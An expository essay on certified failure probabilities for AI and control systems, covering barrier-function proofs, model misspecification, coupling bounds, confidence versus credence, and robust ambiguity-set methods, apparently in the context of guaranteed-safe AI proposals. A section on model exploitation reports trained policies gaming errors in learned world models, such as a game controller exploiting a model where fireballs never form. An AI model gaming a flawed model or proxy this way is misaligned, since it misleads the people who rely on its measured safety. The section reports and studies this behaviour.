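# Certified failure probabilities and misspecified world models in provable AI safety

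## What a certified failure probability is a probability of

A certified failure probability is a proven upper bound on the probability that a system will violate a safety specification, computed under a stated model of the system and its surroundings. Control engineers compute such bounds for robots and vehicles, and some AI researchers now want developers to provide them for powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs in which an AI system would have a quantitative guarantee that it meets its specification "with respect to the world model". A world model is a mathematical description, usually probabilistic, of what happens in the world when a system acts.

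The certified number is model-relative, meaning that it is true given the assumed model but does not by itself establish anything about the world. A frequency, by contrast, can be found by counting failures, without a model. For example, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

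### The parts of a certificate

A certificate has five parts:

- a stochastic model M, which gives, for every state of the system and every action, the probabilities of the possible next states;
- a policy, the rule that picks an action in each state (often a neural network);
- a safety specification, in the simplest case a set of states that the system must never enter;
- a time horizon, the number of steps over which the guarantee runs;
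- a proof that, when the policy runs in M over that horizon, the probability of a violation is at most δ.

The model and the policy together determine the probability of every possible course of events. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the model's transition probabilities induce a probability measure over trajectories under a given controller. δ is an upper bound on the probability, under that measure, that a trajectory contains a violation, so it has a definite meaning only for a particular model and policy. *VeRecycle* (2025), a paper on certificates for systems that have changed since certification, accordingly defines a certificate for one system, one policy and one specification.

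For many noisy systems, a safety guarantee can only cover a finite horizon. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the example of a controller that tries to keep a number between −1 and 1 while standard Gaussian noise is added to it at every step. Even the best controller has at least a 30% chance of failing at each step, so over an unlimited run it is sure to fail.

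### From a neural network controller to a bound

Let x be the state, π the neural network controller and ω the random disturbance at a given step, such as a gust of wind. The next state is f(x, π(x), ω), where f describes the dynamics. The proof starts from an assumption about ω.

(A) **Assumed:** whatever has happened so far, the next ω follows the distribution d.

Then comes a function B that gives every state a number, a kind of danger score. Control theorists call it a barrier function, and Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, represent it as a neural network of its own. It has to satisfy four conditions:

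(1) B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.

(2) B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.

(3) B(x) ≤ γ at every permitted starting state.

(4) At every safe state, the average of B(f(x, π(x), ω)), with ω drawn from d, is at most B(x) + β.

Now let W be B(x) plus β times the number of steps remaining. In one step condition (4) lets the first term rise by at most β on average, while the second term falls by exactly β, so the expected value of W never rises. Probability theorists call such a process a supermartingale. Stop it when the system first enters an unsafe state, or at the horizon H if that never happens. At the start W is at most γ + βH, so its expected value at the stopping point is at most γ + βH as well. But W is never negative, and by condition (2) it is at least 1 in every run that ended in an unsafe state. Those runs alone add at least their own probability to the expected value. Hence

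P(violation within H steps, under M) ≤ γ + βH = δ.

Assumption (A) specifies the noise distribution d, which the proof uses only in condition (4), where it averages over d. Conditions (1) to (3) concern B alone, and the rest is algebra. A computer can check the conditions and the algebra, but (A) is assumed without proof. The proof needs slightly less than (A), since any disturbance that satisfies condition (4) yields the same δ, even if its distribution is not d. Errors in the noise model matter when they push the average in (4) above the allowance β.

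In practice, condition (4) takes the most work to establish, because it has to hold at infinitely many states and B and π are both neural networks. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train the two networks together. A verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks a stricter inequality at the grid points, with a margin wide enough to cover the states in between. Points that fail the check go back into training as counterexamples. Their certificate is a variant in which the score must fall on average until the system reaches a target, so it needs no fixed horizon. On three control tasks, they verified probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4% of reaching the target without touching the unsafe region. The first task was a two-dimensional system with noise drawn from a triangular distribution, and the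 93.3% is proved only for that distribution.

A certificate can also be loose inside its own model, certifying a lower probability of safety than the model implies. For one model of a vehicle, Mathiesen and colleagues certified a safety probability of 87%, while an older method with polynomial barriers either certified 0% or ran out of computing resources. The difference came from the proof method, since the vehicle was the same. This kind of looseness can only understate safety, whereas errors in the model can also overstate it.

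### The same proof with a wrong number in it

Suppose a system is so simple that no neural network is necessary. At each step it fails with probability p, regardless of the past, and it has to run for 1,000 steps. In the engineer's model, p is one in a million. Let B be 0 while the system works and 1 once it has failed. Then γ is 0, β is p, and the certified failure probability is 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.1%.

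The true value of p is one in 100,000, so the real probability of a failure within 1,000 steps is about 1%, ten times the certified figure. Operators who rely on the certificate will expect no more than about 100 failures in 100,000 such runs, but they will see about 1,000.

The proof is correct for a system with p equal to one in a million, so a proof checker will still accept it after the thousandth failure. Condition (4) holds in the model, but the real machine violates it because its danger score rises by 0.00001 per step on average, which exceeds the β of 0.000001.

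### Chance, credence and confidence

"The failure probability is at most 0.1%" can mean at least three things, and people who report such numbers do not always indicate which.

One kind of probability is chance inside the model, and the certificate's δ is of this kind. For example, if every step fails with probability one in a million, a run of 1,000 steps fails with probability at most 0.1%. This statement is about the modelled process, so it stays true whatever the real machine does. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learned world models go wrong, uses the common labels "aleatoric uncertainty" for randomness in the environment and "epistemic uncertainty" for doubt about the model itself.

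A credence puts a number on that doubt. An engineer might write, "Given the test logs and the record of similar machines, I put 90% probability on p being no higher than one in a million." p has one definite value, and the 90% describes what she has reason to believe about it. Bayesian statistics has rules for revising a probability distribution over p as data arrive. A colleague who began with a different prior can arrive at 70% from the same logs without making an arithmetic error. Some AI safety proposals replace δ with the failure probability averaged over such a distribution.

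Having 99% confidence in a bound on p means that the method that produced the bound yields a correct one for at least 99% of the data sets that testing could have produced. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this definition to the statistician Jerzy Neyman and distinguishes the procedure, which has a success rate, from the one interval it produces. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* likewise explains that the parameter is fixed and the interval is random, so a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.9 does not mean that the parameter has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

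In a factory where only 10 machines out of 10,000 meet the required limit on p and the rest narrowly miss it, a test with 99% confidence passes about 1% of the bad machines, which is about 100, and at most 10 good ones. More than nine in ten of the machines that pass are bad, even though the test has the 99% confidence it claims. It is therefore a misreading to take 99% confidence as a 99% chance that a machine that passed is good. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found the misreading in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience and substantial education.

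### "With confidence 99%, the failure probability is at most 0.1%"

A statement of this form puts a probability over runs of the system (the 0.1%) inside a confidence over data sets (the 99%). Such statements arise when engineers learn part of the model from samples.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees of this form in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. "PAC" stands for probably approximately correct, where "probably" is the outer layer and "approximately" the inner one. They assume the dynamics f are known and the distribution of ω is unknown, and replace d with a finite collection of recorded disturbances. For barrier functions with m adjustable coefficients, one of their theorems shows that (2/ε)(m + ln(1/α)) samples suffice, where ε is the tolerated per-step failure probability and α is the permitted chance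 of an unlucky data set. For the 1,000-step system, with a tolerance of one in a million per step, 99% confidence and ten coefficients, this is about 29 million samples.

Before anyone collects data, the probability that the procedure certifies the system and the system then fails in a given run is at most 1% + 0.1%, or 1.1%. Most of this bound comes from the 1% allowance for unlucky data sets. For those data sets, the guarantee doesn't limit the true failure probability, which might be 0.2% or 50%.

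The 99% also accounts only for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Wu and colleagues assume that the recorded disturbances are independent draws from the distribution that will govern the system in use. Suppose the engineer with the 1,000-step system watches 4.6 million test steps and sees no failure. If p were above one in a million, the probability of seeing no failures would be below 1%, so she can state with 99% confidence that p is at most one in a million. If p during the test had been one in 100,000, that probability would have been about 1 in 10²⁰. So if the deployed machines then fail at a rate of one in 100,000, an unlucky sample is not a serious explanation. The test steps and the deployed steps came from different processes, which the confidence level doesn't account for. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how this could happen with self-driving cars. A safe record over a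 million miles may stop being a guide once human drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them.

None of the three is the rate at which deployed systems fail. Chance inside the model equals that rate when the model is right. A credence is a judgement, which may match what happens well or badly. Confidence is the long-run frequency with which the bounds would be correct if the data were collected repeatedly, not how often the system fails.

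### Wrong parameter, wrong structure

Misspecification means that the true process is not among the models considered. The 1,000-step certificate is an example because the engineer considered only one model, with p at one in a million, and the true value of p is different. Realizability is the assumption that the true process is among the models considered and has positive prior probability. It would hold if she had considered four values of p, from one in ten million to one in 10,000 by factors of ten, and given each some prior weight. Even a small weight on the true value would be enough, because test data could then raise that weight.

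Her mistake there concerns a parameter, because the form of the model was right but a number in it was wrong. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, note that classical methods treat all transition probabilities as exactly known, although quantities such as failure rates rarely are. In their main example, an object moves along a line, and its next position is its current position, plus a push from the controller, plus u₁, plus u₂ times a uniform random number. Both parameters can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the method aims to prove a guarantee for a whole region of these values, and so for a set of models. But if the real object has momentum, its next position depends on its last two positions, so no choice of u₁ and u₂ describes it and the structure of the model is wrong.

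Modellers often introduce structural error for convenience. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) tested a controller on a simulated four-legged robot on a narrow path. They treated the gap between a simplified model of walking and the full dynamics as random noise, which their theorem assumes is drawn independently from the same distribution at each step. The gap presumably depends on posture and speed. If so, errors at neighbouring steps are correlated, and independent draws do not reproduce that correlation.

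Whether an error is one of parameter or of structure can depend on the level at which the engineer builds the model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a standard safety engineering calculation in which two redundant components that each fail with probability at most 1/n, independently of each other, both fail together with probability at most 1/n². Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 steps would then fail together once in a million, as in the running example. Suppose, however, that nine in every 1,000 of a sensor's failures come from a cause that knocks out both, such as a shared power supply. The joint rate becomes about one in 100,000. If the engineer's model contains only the overall rate p, the error is in a parameter, and the engineer could repair it by considering a range of values for p. If the model contains two independent sensors, the error is in its structure, because each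 sensor does fail once in 1,000 steps, and no pair of independent rates that fits the sensors' individual records gives the machine's real joint rate.

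## How model error carries over into the certified number

The certificate for the 1,000-step system was wrong by a factor of ten because the engineer's model had the wrong failure probability for each step. The example gave the true probability, so the error was easy to calculate. In practice nobody knows the true process, but an engineer who can bound her model's error at each step can also bound the error in the certified failure probability.

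The per-step model error, ε, is the largest difference between the model's probability for an event at the next step, such as "the machine fails", and the event's true probability. The maximum is over all such events and all states that the policy can reach. In the running example, the model is wrong only about the probability of failure, so ε is 0.00001 − 0.000001, or nine in a million.

### Running the model and the world side by side

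We can simulate the model and the world together from the same starting state. While they are in the same state, the policy picks the same action in both. For each possible next state, we take the smaller of the probabilities that the model and the world give it. These smaller probabilities add up to at least 1 − ε, because the two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation. With probability equal to this sum, we draw one next state in proportion to the smaller probabilities and use it in both simulations. Otherwise, we draw a next state separately for each simulation, from what remains of its distribution after subtracting the smaller probabilities.

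Each simulation on its own still has exactly the right probabilities. Probability theorists call this construction a coupling, and the bound follows from it in three steps.

(1) If the two simulations have followed the same path so far, they also match at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε.

(2) So they follow the same path for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

(3) If an event depends only on the path, such as "the system enters an unsafe state within n steps", it happens in both simulations or in neither when their paths are identical. Its probabilities in the two simulations therefore differ by at most the probability that the paths have separated.

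Hence

|P(event, in the world) − P(event, under M)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

The last inequality holds because the chance of separating at some point is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the bound for processes whose next step depends only on the current state, including those with infinitely many states. The argument also works when the next step depends on earlier states, provided ε is the largest difference over all histories, not only current states.

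If a system has a certified failure probability of δ, then its real failure probability is at most δ + nε. In the running example, nε is 1,000 × 0.000009, or 0.9 percentage points, so the real failure probability is at most 0.1% + 0.9% = 1.0%. Its actual value is 0.995%, so the bound is almost exact here.

### When the bound is tight

Bian and Abate give a case in which the gap equals 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ exactly. One process never reaches the bad state, while the other moves there with probability ε at every step and stays. The running example is nearly the same, but its model has a small failure probability instead of none. In both cases, the model's error affects only the probability of failure and has the same sign at every step, and the system cannot recover once it fails.

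Other errors affect the result much less. Bian and Abate also test the bound on a toy weather model, in which they replace a continuous humidity variable with 1,000 discrete levels. The simplified model gives a 36.54% chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three. The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.3 percentage points. The exact answer is 36.58%, so the real error is about 0.04 points. The size of the errors alone is not enough to predict that the real error will be so far below the bound.

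A certificate of δ over n steps therefore needs a model that is accurate to about δ/n per step. With a larger ε, the term for model error can exceed δ. For a δ of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, the model has to get the probability of every next-step event right to within one in a million. Tightening the proof doesn't reduce model error. If a better barrier function lowers δ from 0.1% to one in a billion with a model of that same accuracy, the real failure probability could still be 0.1%.

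The error grows faster when the specification limits total harm instead of the probability of a single event. Once two processes separate, they can differ at every remaining step, so the error in a total can reach about εn²/2. Reinforcement learning researchers call this result the simulation lemma, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the tightest version of it with the same overlap argument. Suppose that the 1,000-step machine stays broken after it fails, and that the specification limits the expected number of broken steps. The model gives about 0.5 and the real machine about 5, and the difference of 4.5 matches the formula's limit.

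### Safe in the model, so safe in the world with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ

Dalrymple and colleagues use a bound of this kind to answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that a world model can include uncertainty about itself and that the guarantee can take this uncertainty into account. In their example, a specification covers n steps, and we have reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model, we should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

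This follows from the coupling argument with δ = 0. If the policy never violates the specification in the model, it can do so in the world only after the two paths have separated. But the remark depends on several assumptions.

The guarantee for the world is (1 − ε)ⁿ only if the proof rules out violations in the model completely. If the proof only bounds their probability by δ, the guarantee drops to (1 − ε)ⁿ − δ.

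The limit on ε has to hold at every state the policy reaches, whatever happened earlier in the run, so a limit on the average error is not enough. Suppose a model is wrong once in 10,000 steps on average over the test data, but the policy spends its time in an unusual region where the model is wrong once in ten steps. After 50 steps in that region, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

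The specification must also mean the same thing in the model and in the world. A model could match a chemical plant step for step and still miss the poisoning of the river downstream if it leaves out the river.

The phrase "wrong with probability at most ε per step" is also ambiguous. The coupling argument treats ε as a difference between two sets of probabilities, which can introduce a new error at each step. An engineer might instead mean that she has credence 1 − ε that the whole model is exactly right. The exponent then disappears, and she should have credence of at least 1 − ε that the system is safe, however long it runs, because a correct model stays correct at every step.

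The remark assumes a value for ε that cannot be derived from the proof. Engineers can estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with data, but the estimate has to cover all the states that matter. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that researchers can already learn world models with a measurable error. But the current estimators are conservative, and many assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored every state. These assumptions fail when the policy changes.

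Even a small ε gives only a weak guarantee over a long horizon. Suppose that ε is one in 10,000, which would be impressive for a model of anything complicated, and that the system runs for 10,000 steps, or less than three hours at one step per second. The guaranteed probability of safety is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This is only a lower bound, since the policy may well be safe in many of the situations that the model gets wrong, but the calculation gives no reason to expect more. Raising the bound to 99% over the same run would require an ε of about one in a million.

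### Independence in fault trees

An engineer who checks only some next-step events can badly underestimate ε. Some earlier work on verification, for example, compares only the probabilities of moving into whole groups of states that the modeller links together as similar. Bian and Abate give a counterexample in which a group is a long row of states, each nearly identical to its neighbours. One process jumps to the end of the row that always leads to a particular outcome, and the other jumps to the end that never does. Both have moved into the same group, so the measured error at that step is zero. One step later, the outcome has probability 1 in one process and 0 in the other.

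The independence assumption in a fault tree can hide an error in a similar way. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a system failure down into combinations of component failures, so that engineers can calculate the system's failure probability from those of its parts. The earlier calculation for two redundant sensors, which gave one joint failure in a million steps, is a small fault tree. If the shared power supply causes one in ten of each sensor's failures, both sensors fail together about once in 10,000 steps, a hundred times the calculated rate.

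The model that treats the sensors as independent gives the correct failure probability for each one, but it underestimates the probability that both fail by about one in 10,000 per step. Over 1,000 steps, it gives a system failure probability of 0.1%, while the true figure is about 9.6%.

Adding sensors makes the discrepancy worse. A third sensor of the same kind lowers the calculated rate on the certificate by a factor of 1,000, to one in a billion. But if that sensor uses the same power supply, the true rate is still about one in 10,000.

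Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that this calculation could apply to a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar, or to an ensemble of different AI models that detect malicious inputs, if the components fail independently. Independence is more plausible for the car because its sensors rely on different physics, although heavy snow could affect all three. It is doubtful for the ensemble because models that learned from much the same data are likely to miss some of the same inputs, and an attacker will look for those inputs.

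### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

The coupling argument takes the policy as given. In practice, developers choose the policy because it does well in the model, and this makes the model's errors more harmful.

Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate policies, each with a true failure probability of 1%. Her model estimates the risk of each one with a random error that is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. She deploys the policy with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about 0.5%, but the policy's true failure probability is still 1%. With 1,000 candidates, the lowest estimate would be about 0.35%. Although the model's estimate for each policy is unbiased, choosing the lowest one favors policies whose risk the model has underestimated.

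Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. In general, write rᵢ for the true risk of policy i and r̂ᵢ for an estimate that is right on average. Then

E[estimate for the chosen policy] = E[minᵢ r̂ᵢ] ≤ minᵢ E[r̂ᵢ] = minᵢ rᵢ ≤ E[true risk of the chosen policy].

The first inequality holds because the minimum of several estimates is never above the estimate for any one policy. The curse is mild when the candidates differ greatly in true risk, since the best one will usually be selected despite the errors. It is severe when there are many candidates and large errors, and training a neural network controller is in effect a search through an enormous number of candidates.

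Reinforcement learning researchers call it model exploitation when an agent learns to take advantage of errors in a learned world model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a small controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. When the model's predictions had very little randomness, the model got stuck in a pattern in which the monsters never formed any fireballs. Policies trained in this model survived for the maximum 2,100 time steps most of the time, but in the real game they did worse than a policy that acted at random. A safety certificate computed in that model would have been valid for the model but useless for the real game.

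Adding randomness to the model's predictions helped. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a version of the same work, the controller survived for an average of 918 steps in a noisier model and 1,092 steps in the real game. The noisier model was harder than the game, so it gave a conservative estimate of survival time. Too much noise would have made the model too hard to learn in. Ha and Schmidhuber tuned the amount by checking scores in the real game, which is not an option when a real failure would be catastrophic.

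Developers now train language model agents in a similar way. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), a language model predicts the result of running an agent's solution, so the solution doesn't have to be run. Training then optimizes for the predicted score, which the paper acknowledges can differ from the real one.

The bound of δ + nε still holds for a policy that developers chose by optimisation, but only if ε covers the states that the policy reaches, and optimisation can change those states. Delgrange gives the hypothetical example of a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. It finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited and that the model predicts to be safe, but the shortcut has forklift traffic that was absent from the model's training data. An ε measured in the corridor might have been tiny and accurate there, but it would not measure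 the model's error in the shortcut.

The same pattern appears in learned models of mazes. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) pretrained models on 500 recorded moves each, and the models predicted between 84% and 88% of moves correctly. Such a model can let an agent walk through walls, and an agent looking for the shortest route has an incentive to do so. The researchers then corrected the models with 1,600 judgements about which of several simulated paths was more realistic, concentrating on places where the models were most uncertain, and accuracy rose to between 94% and 97%. They measured how well the models predicted moves, but not how much better agents then did in the true maze. A planner can still exploit a model that is 97% accurate if the remaining 3% includes a false gap in a wall.

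Improving the model doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the world. It proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, any model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the real one is exploitable, except in the trivial case where all policies come out equal. The result covers any policy set that includes all small variations on some policy, and it still holds when only near-optimal policies are allowed. However, the reversal might be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find it.

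The paper also shows that if each step's reward is between 0 and 1, no reversal can be larger than t as long as the planning horizon is shorter than about √(t/ε). In the running example, ε is nine in a million, so if t is 1, the maximum reward for one step, the limit is about 330 steps. The guarantee does not cover longer horizons, though planning over them may still be safe.

Exploitation is sometimes hard to detect. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans by optimising actions inside a learned model. On a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual rewards differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this is probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans from the real state at every step. The model then has to be accurate for only a few steps at a time. A certificate for a 1,000-step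 run lacks this protection because its proof relies on the model at all 1,000 steps.

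## Proving the guarantee against a set of models

The bound δ + nε holds for every process whose next-step probabilities stay within ε of the model's, so the engineer only has to believe that the real machine is one of these processes. A proof can also start from an ambiguity set, which is a set of models, any of which might be true. The certified failure probability is then the highest one that any model in the set gives.

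For the 1,000-step machine, the engineer could replace her single value of p, one in a million, with the range from 0 to one in 100,000. In the barrier proof, only condition (4) changes. The danger score may now rise by at most β on average under every value of p in the range, so β has to be 0.00001, and the certified failure probability becomes 1,000 × 0.00001, or 1%. The certificate now covers the true probability of 0.995%. But the certified probability is ten times as high as before, which would have been needlessly pessimistic if p really had been one in a million.

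### Robust value iteration

Most systems have more than two states, which makes the worst member of the set harder to spot. An interval Markov decision process is a model with finitely many states and actions that gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of an exact value. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents software that finds worst-case probabilities for such models. The method, robust value iteration, works backwards from the end of the run while an imaginary adversary picks probabilities within the limits.

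Take a machine that can be working, worn or failed, and that stays failed once it has failed:

| From | To working | To worn | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Worn | 0 to 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.20 |

(1) With no steps left, the risk is 1 for a failed machine and 0 for the other two.

(2) With one step left, the adversary makes failure as likely as the limits allow. The risk is 2% for a working machine and 20% for a worn one.

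(3) With two steps left, the adversary ranks the next states by their risks from (2), with failed highest, then worn, then working. For a working machine, it first gives every next state its lower limit, which uses up 0.91 of the probability. It then gives the remaining 0.09 to the highest-ranked states, 0.02 to failed and 0.07 to worn, which brings both to their upper limits. The risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 5.4%. The same procedure gives 36% for a worn machine.

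(4) Each further step repeats (3) with the newest risks. With three steps left, a working machine has a risk of 9.7%.

An adversary that tried to keep the machine running would rank the states in the opposite order, giving a failure probability of about 0.14% over the same three steps. If the limits are right, the true probability lies between the two figures.

If the engineer can also choose actions, such as running the machine at half speed, the algorithm computes the worst-case risk of each action and picks the action with the lowest. If the true model is in the set, this avoids the optimiser's curse, because the worst-case risk of every action, including the one selected, is at least as high as its true risk. If the true model is outside the set, the search may still select an action because its risk is underestimated.

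Computation is rarely the obstacle. The largest benchmark model in *IntervalMDP.jl* had tens of millions of transitions, and the software processed 200 steps of it in 30 seconds on a graphics processor.

### What the adversary may change

In step (3) the adversary chose probabilities for the working machine independently of its choice for the worn one, and it could choose differently again with three steps left. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) uses the standard name for the independence between states and actions, the rectangular property. This property lets the algorithm find the worst case at each state separately, but it also allows combinations of probabilities that the engineer may know to be impossible.

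Suppose a gearbox has to run for one hot hour and one cold hour, and nobody knows which of two oils is in it. With light oil, it fails with probability 10% in the hot hour and never in the cold one. With heavy oil, it fails with probability 10% in the cold hour and never in the hot one. The total failure probability is therefore 10% with either oil. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose light oil for the hot hour and heavy oil for the cold one, so the certified failure probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. This is a valid upper bound, but it is nearly twice the risk under either oil.

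In some problems, an adversary gains nothing from being able to change the transition probabilities at each step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, shows this for problems with no fixed horizon in which later rewards count for less. It proves that if the set of models is independent from state to state, one fixed choice of transition probabilities comes as close as desired to the worst case.

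This freedom also broadens the guarantee. The 1% certificate for the 1,000-step machine holds even if p changes with the weather or rises as the machine ages, as long as p never exceeds one in 100,000.

### A ball of noise distributions

When the unknown is a noise distribution, there is no short list of probabilities to put limits on, so engineers take a best guess at the distribution and include every distribution within a certain distance of it. The per-step model error ε would be a poor measure of that distance. If the best guess is built from recorded gusts of wind, it gives all its probability to the exact speeds recorded, while any smooth distribution gives those speeds probability zero. The ε between the two is then 1, the maximum possible, however good the data.

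The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It is the average distance moved under the plan that makes this average smallest. A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of its centre.

Suppose the strongest gusts a drone has recorded reached 8 metres per second, and any gust above 10 will crash it. With a radius of 0.02, the adversary can move 1% of the total probability from 8 to just above 10, because 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. This raises the crash probability to as much as 1% at each step. If the adversary can do this at every step, the worst-case risk over a 100-step flight is about 63%.

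*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses a stricter variant, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits the largest shift instead of the average. With a radius of 0.02, no gust can exceed 8.02, and the worst-case risk is zero. This guarantee is much stronger than the first only because its assumption rules out rare strong gusts. The paper assumes that the true distribution lies in the ball and that the radius is known.

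The radius still has to be found, and *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) splits it into two parts. An adaptive controller keeps the real vehicle close enough to its model to justify a radius fixed in advance, without samples. The radius for the surroundings comes from a finite number of observations.

### Building the set from data

Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances*, carry out the whole procedure, from recorded noise to a certified controller. They assume that the dynamics are known, that the noise is bounded, and that the N recorded disturbances are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The centre of their ball is the recorded data and its radius is

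r = g(N) + φ√d × √(2 ln(1/α)/N).

Here g(N) is an upper limit on the average distance between N samples and the distribution they came from, φ is the width of the range of possible disturbances, d is the number of dimensions, and α is again the permitted chance of an unlucky data set. With probability at least 1 − α, the ball contains the true distribution.

Gracia and colleagues set α to one in a billion, and this high confidence makes the second term only about twice as large as an α of 1% would. But cutting that term to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. For a pendulum in random wind, the radius was 0.177 with 10,000 samples and 0.018 with a million.

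They then divide the state space into regions (40,000 for the pendulum). For each region and action, they count the recorded disturbances that would certainly carry the system into a given next region, and those that might. These counts give an interval for the probability of each transition. They widen the resulting sets to allow for the radius of the ball and for how strongly noise moves the system. Robust value iteration on this finite model yields a controller and lower and upper bounds on the probability that it completes its task safely.

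The final claim nests a confidence around a worst case:

P(over data sets)[ true violation probability ≤ highest violation probability in the ball ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner inequality needs no statistics, because if the true distribution is in the ball, the highest value over the ball is at least the true value. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) uses the same step for a set built from a Bayesian posterior, and there too the result holds only if the set contains the truth. Otherwise, the worst case over the set gives no guaranteed bound on the true value. For the 1,000-step machine, an engineer with 99% confidence in her range for p can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%.

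Gracia and colleagues point out that with one ball for the noise, the chance of error counts only once, because all the transition sets are right whenever the ball is right. The pendulum model has 40,000 regions and five actions, so it has 200,000 sets. If each set had its own one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the guaranteed confidence that all were right would be only 80%, and a finer grid would lower it further.

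This can take a lot of data. They report that the average gap between the lower and upper bounds for the pendulum was 0.744 with 10,000 samples, 0.076 with 100,000 and zero, to three decimal places, with a million. With a gap of 0.744, a controller might have a certified success probability of 20% when the true one is 90%. For a car-like vehicle with random friction, the gap was still 0.447 after 500 million samples. Part of such a gap comes from the grid rather than the noise.

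In thousands of simulated runs from random starting points, the observed success frequencies always fell within the bounds, though Gracia and colleagues do not print the frequencies. This agreement supports the proof and the code, but it can't show that real wind behaves like the simulated wind. Gracia and colleagues assume that the real noise has one fixed distribution, but they let their adversary pick a new one after every step, which makes the bounds more cautious. The worst-case bounds therefore still hold if the wind changes during a flight, provided that its distribution stays within the ball, though the data are evidence only about the wind on the days when it was recorded.

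### Uncertainty without probabilities

Unlike a Bayesian prior, an ambiguity set assigns no probabilities to its members. Suppose the engineer spread her credence evenly over values of p from 0 to one in 100,000. Her average failure probability would be about 0.5%, half the true figure, while the worst case over the same range is 1%. She might prefer the worst case if she had no grounds for an even spread or any other. Economists and philosophers use the term Knightian uncertainty for uncertainty to which no single probability is assigned.

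A standard way to represent a set of models is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that is closed (includes its boundary) and convex (includes every mixture of its members). Including mixtures does not change the worst case, because an average of two risks is never higher than the larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* covers the long history of such models. Computer scientists have an older method for the same purpose, called nondeterminism, in which a model specifies what may happen next but not how likely each outcome is.

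Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling human behaviour as nondeterministic. A model of it that is both accurate and easy to interpret seems out of reach to them, and they note that such a model would itself be a general artificial intelligence. Their world model would instead give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to prove that the specification holds for every combination. In the mailing-list thread *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Jobst Heitzig also doubts that probabilistic models suit human behaviour, or unique events such as existential catastrophes, and finds a worst-case approach more natural.

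A warehouse robot shows how such a proof might work. Suppose a worker can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot needs one second and one metre to stop. If the robot always starts braking while the worker is at least 3 metres away, they cannot collide before it has stopped, however likely the worker is to take any particular path.

Infra-Bayesianism extends this to agents that learn. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor and Vanessa note that because the world contains the agent, it is too complex for the agent to describe exactly with any hypothesis it can compute. They suggest that the agent could still learn some property of the world. In their example, the hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every other bit of a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the remaining bits. The agent picks the policy with the best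 worst case over the set. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

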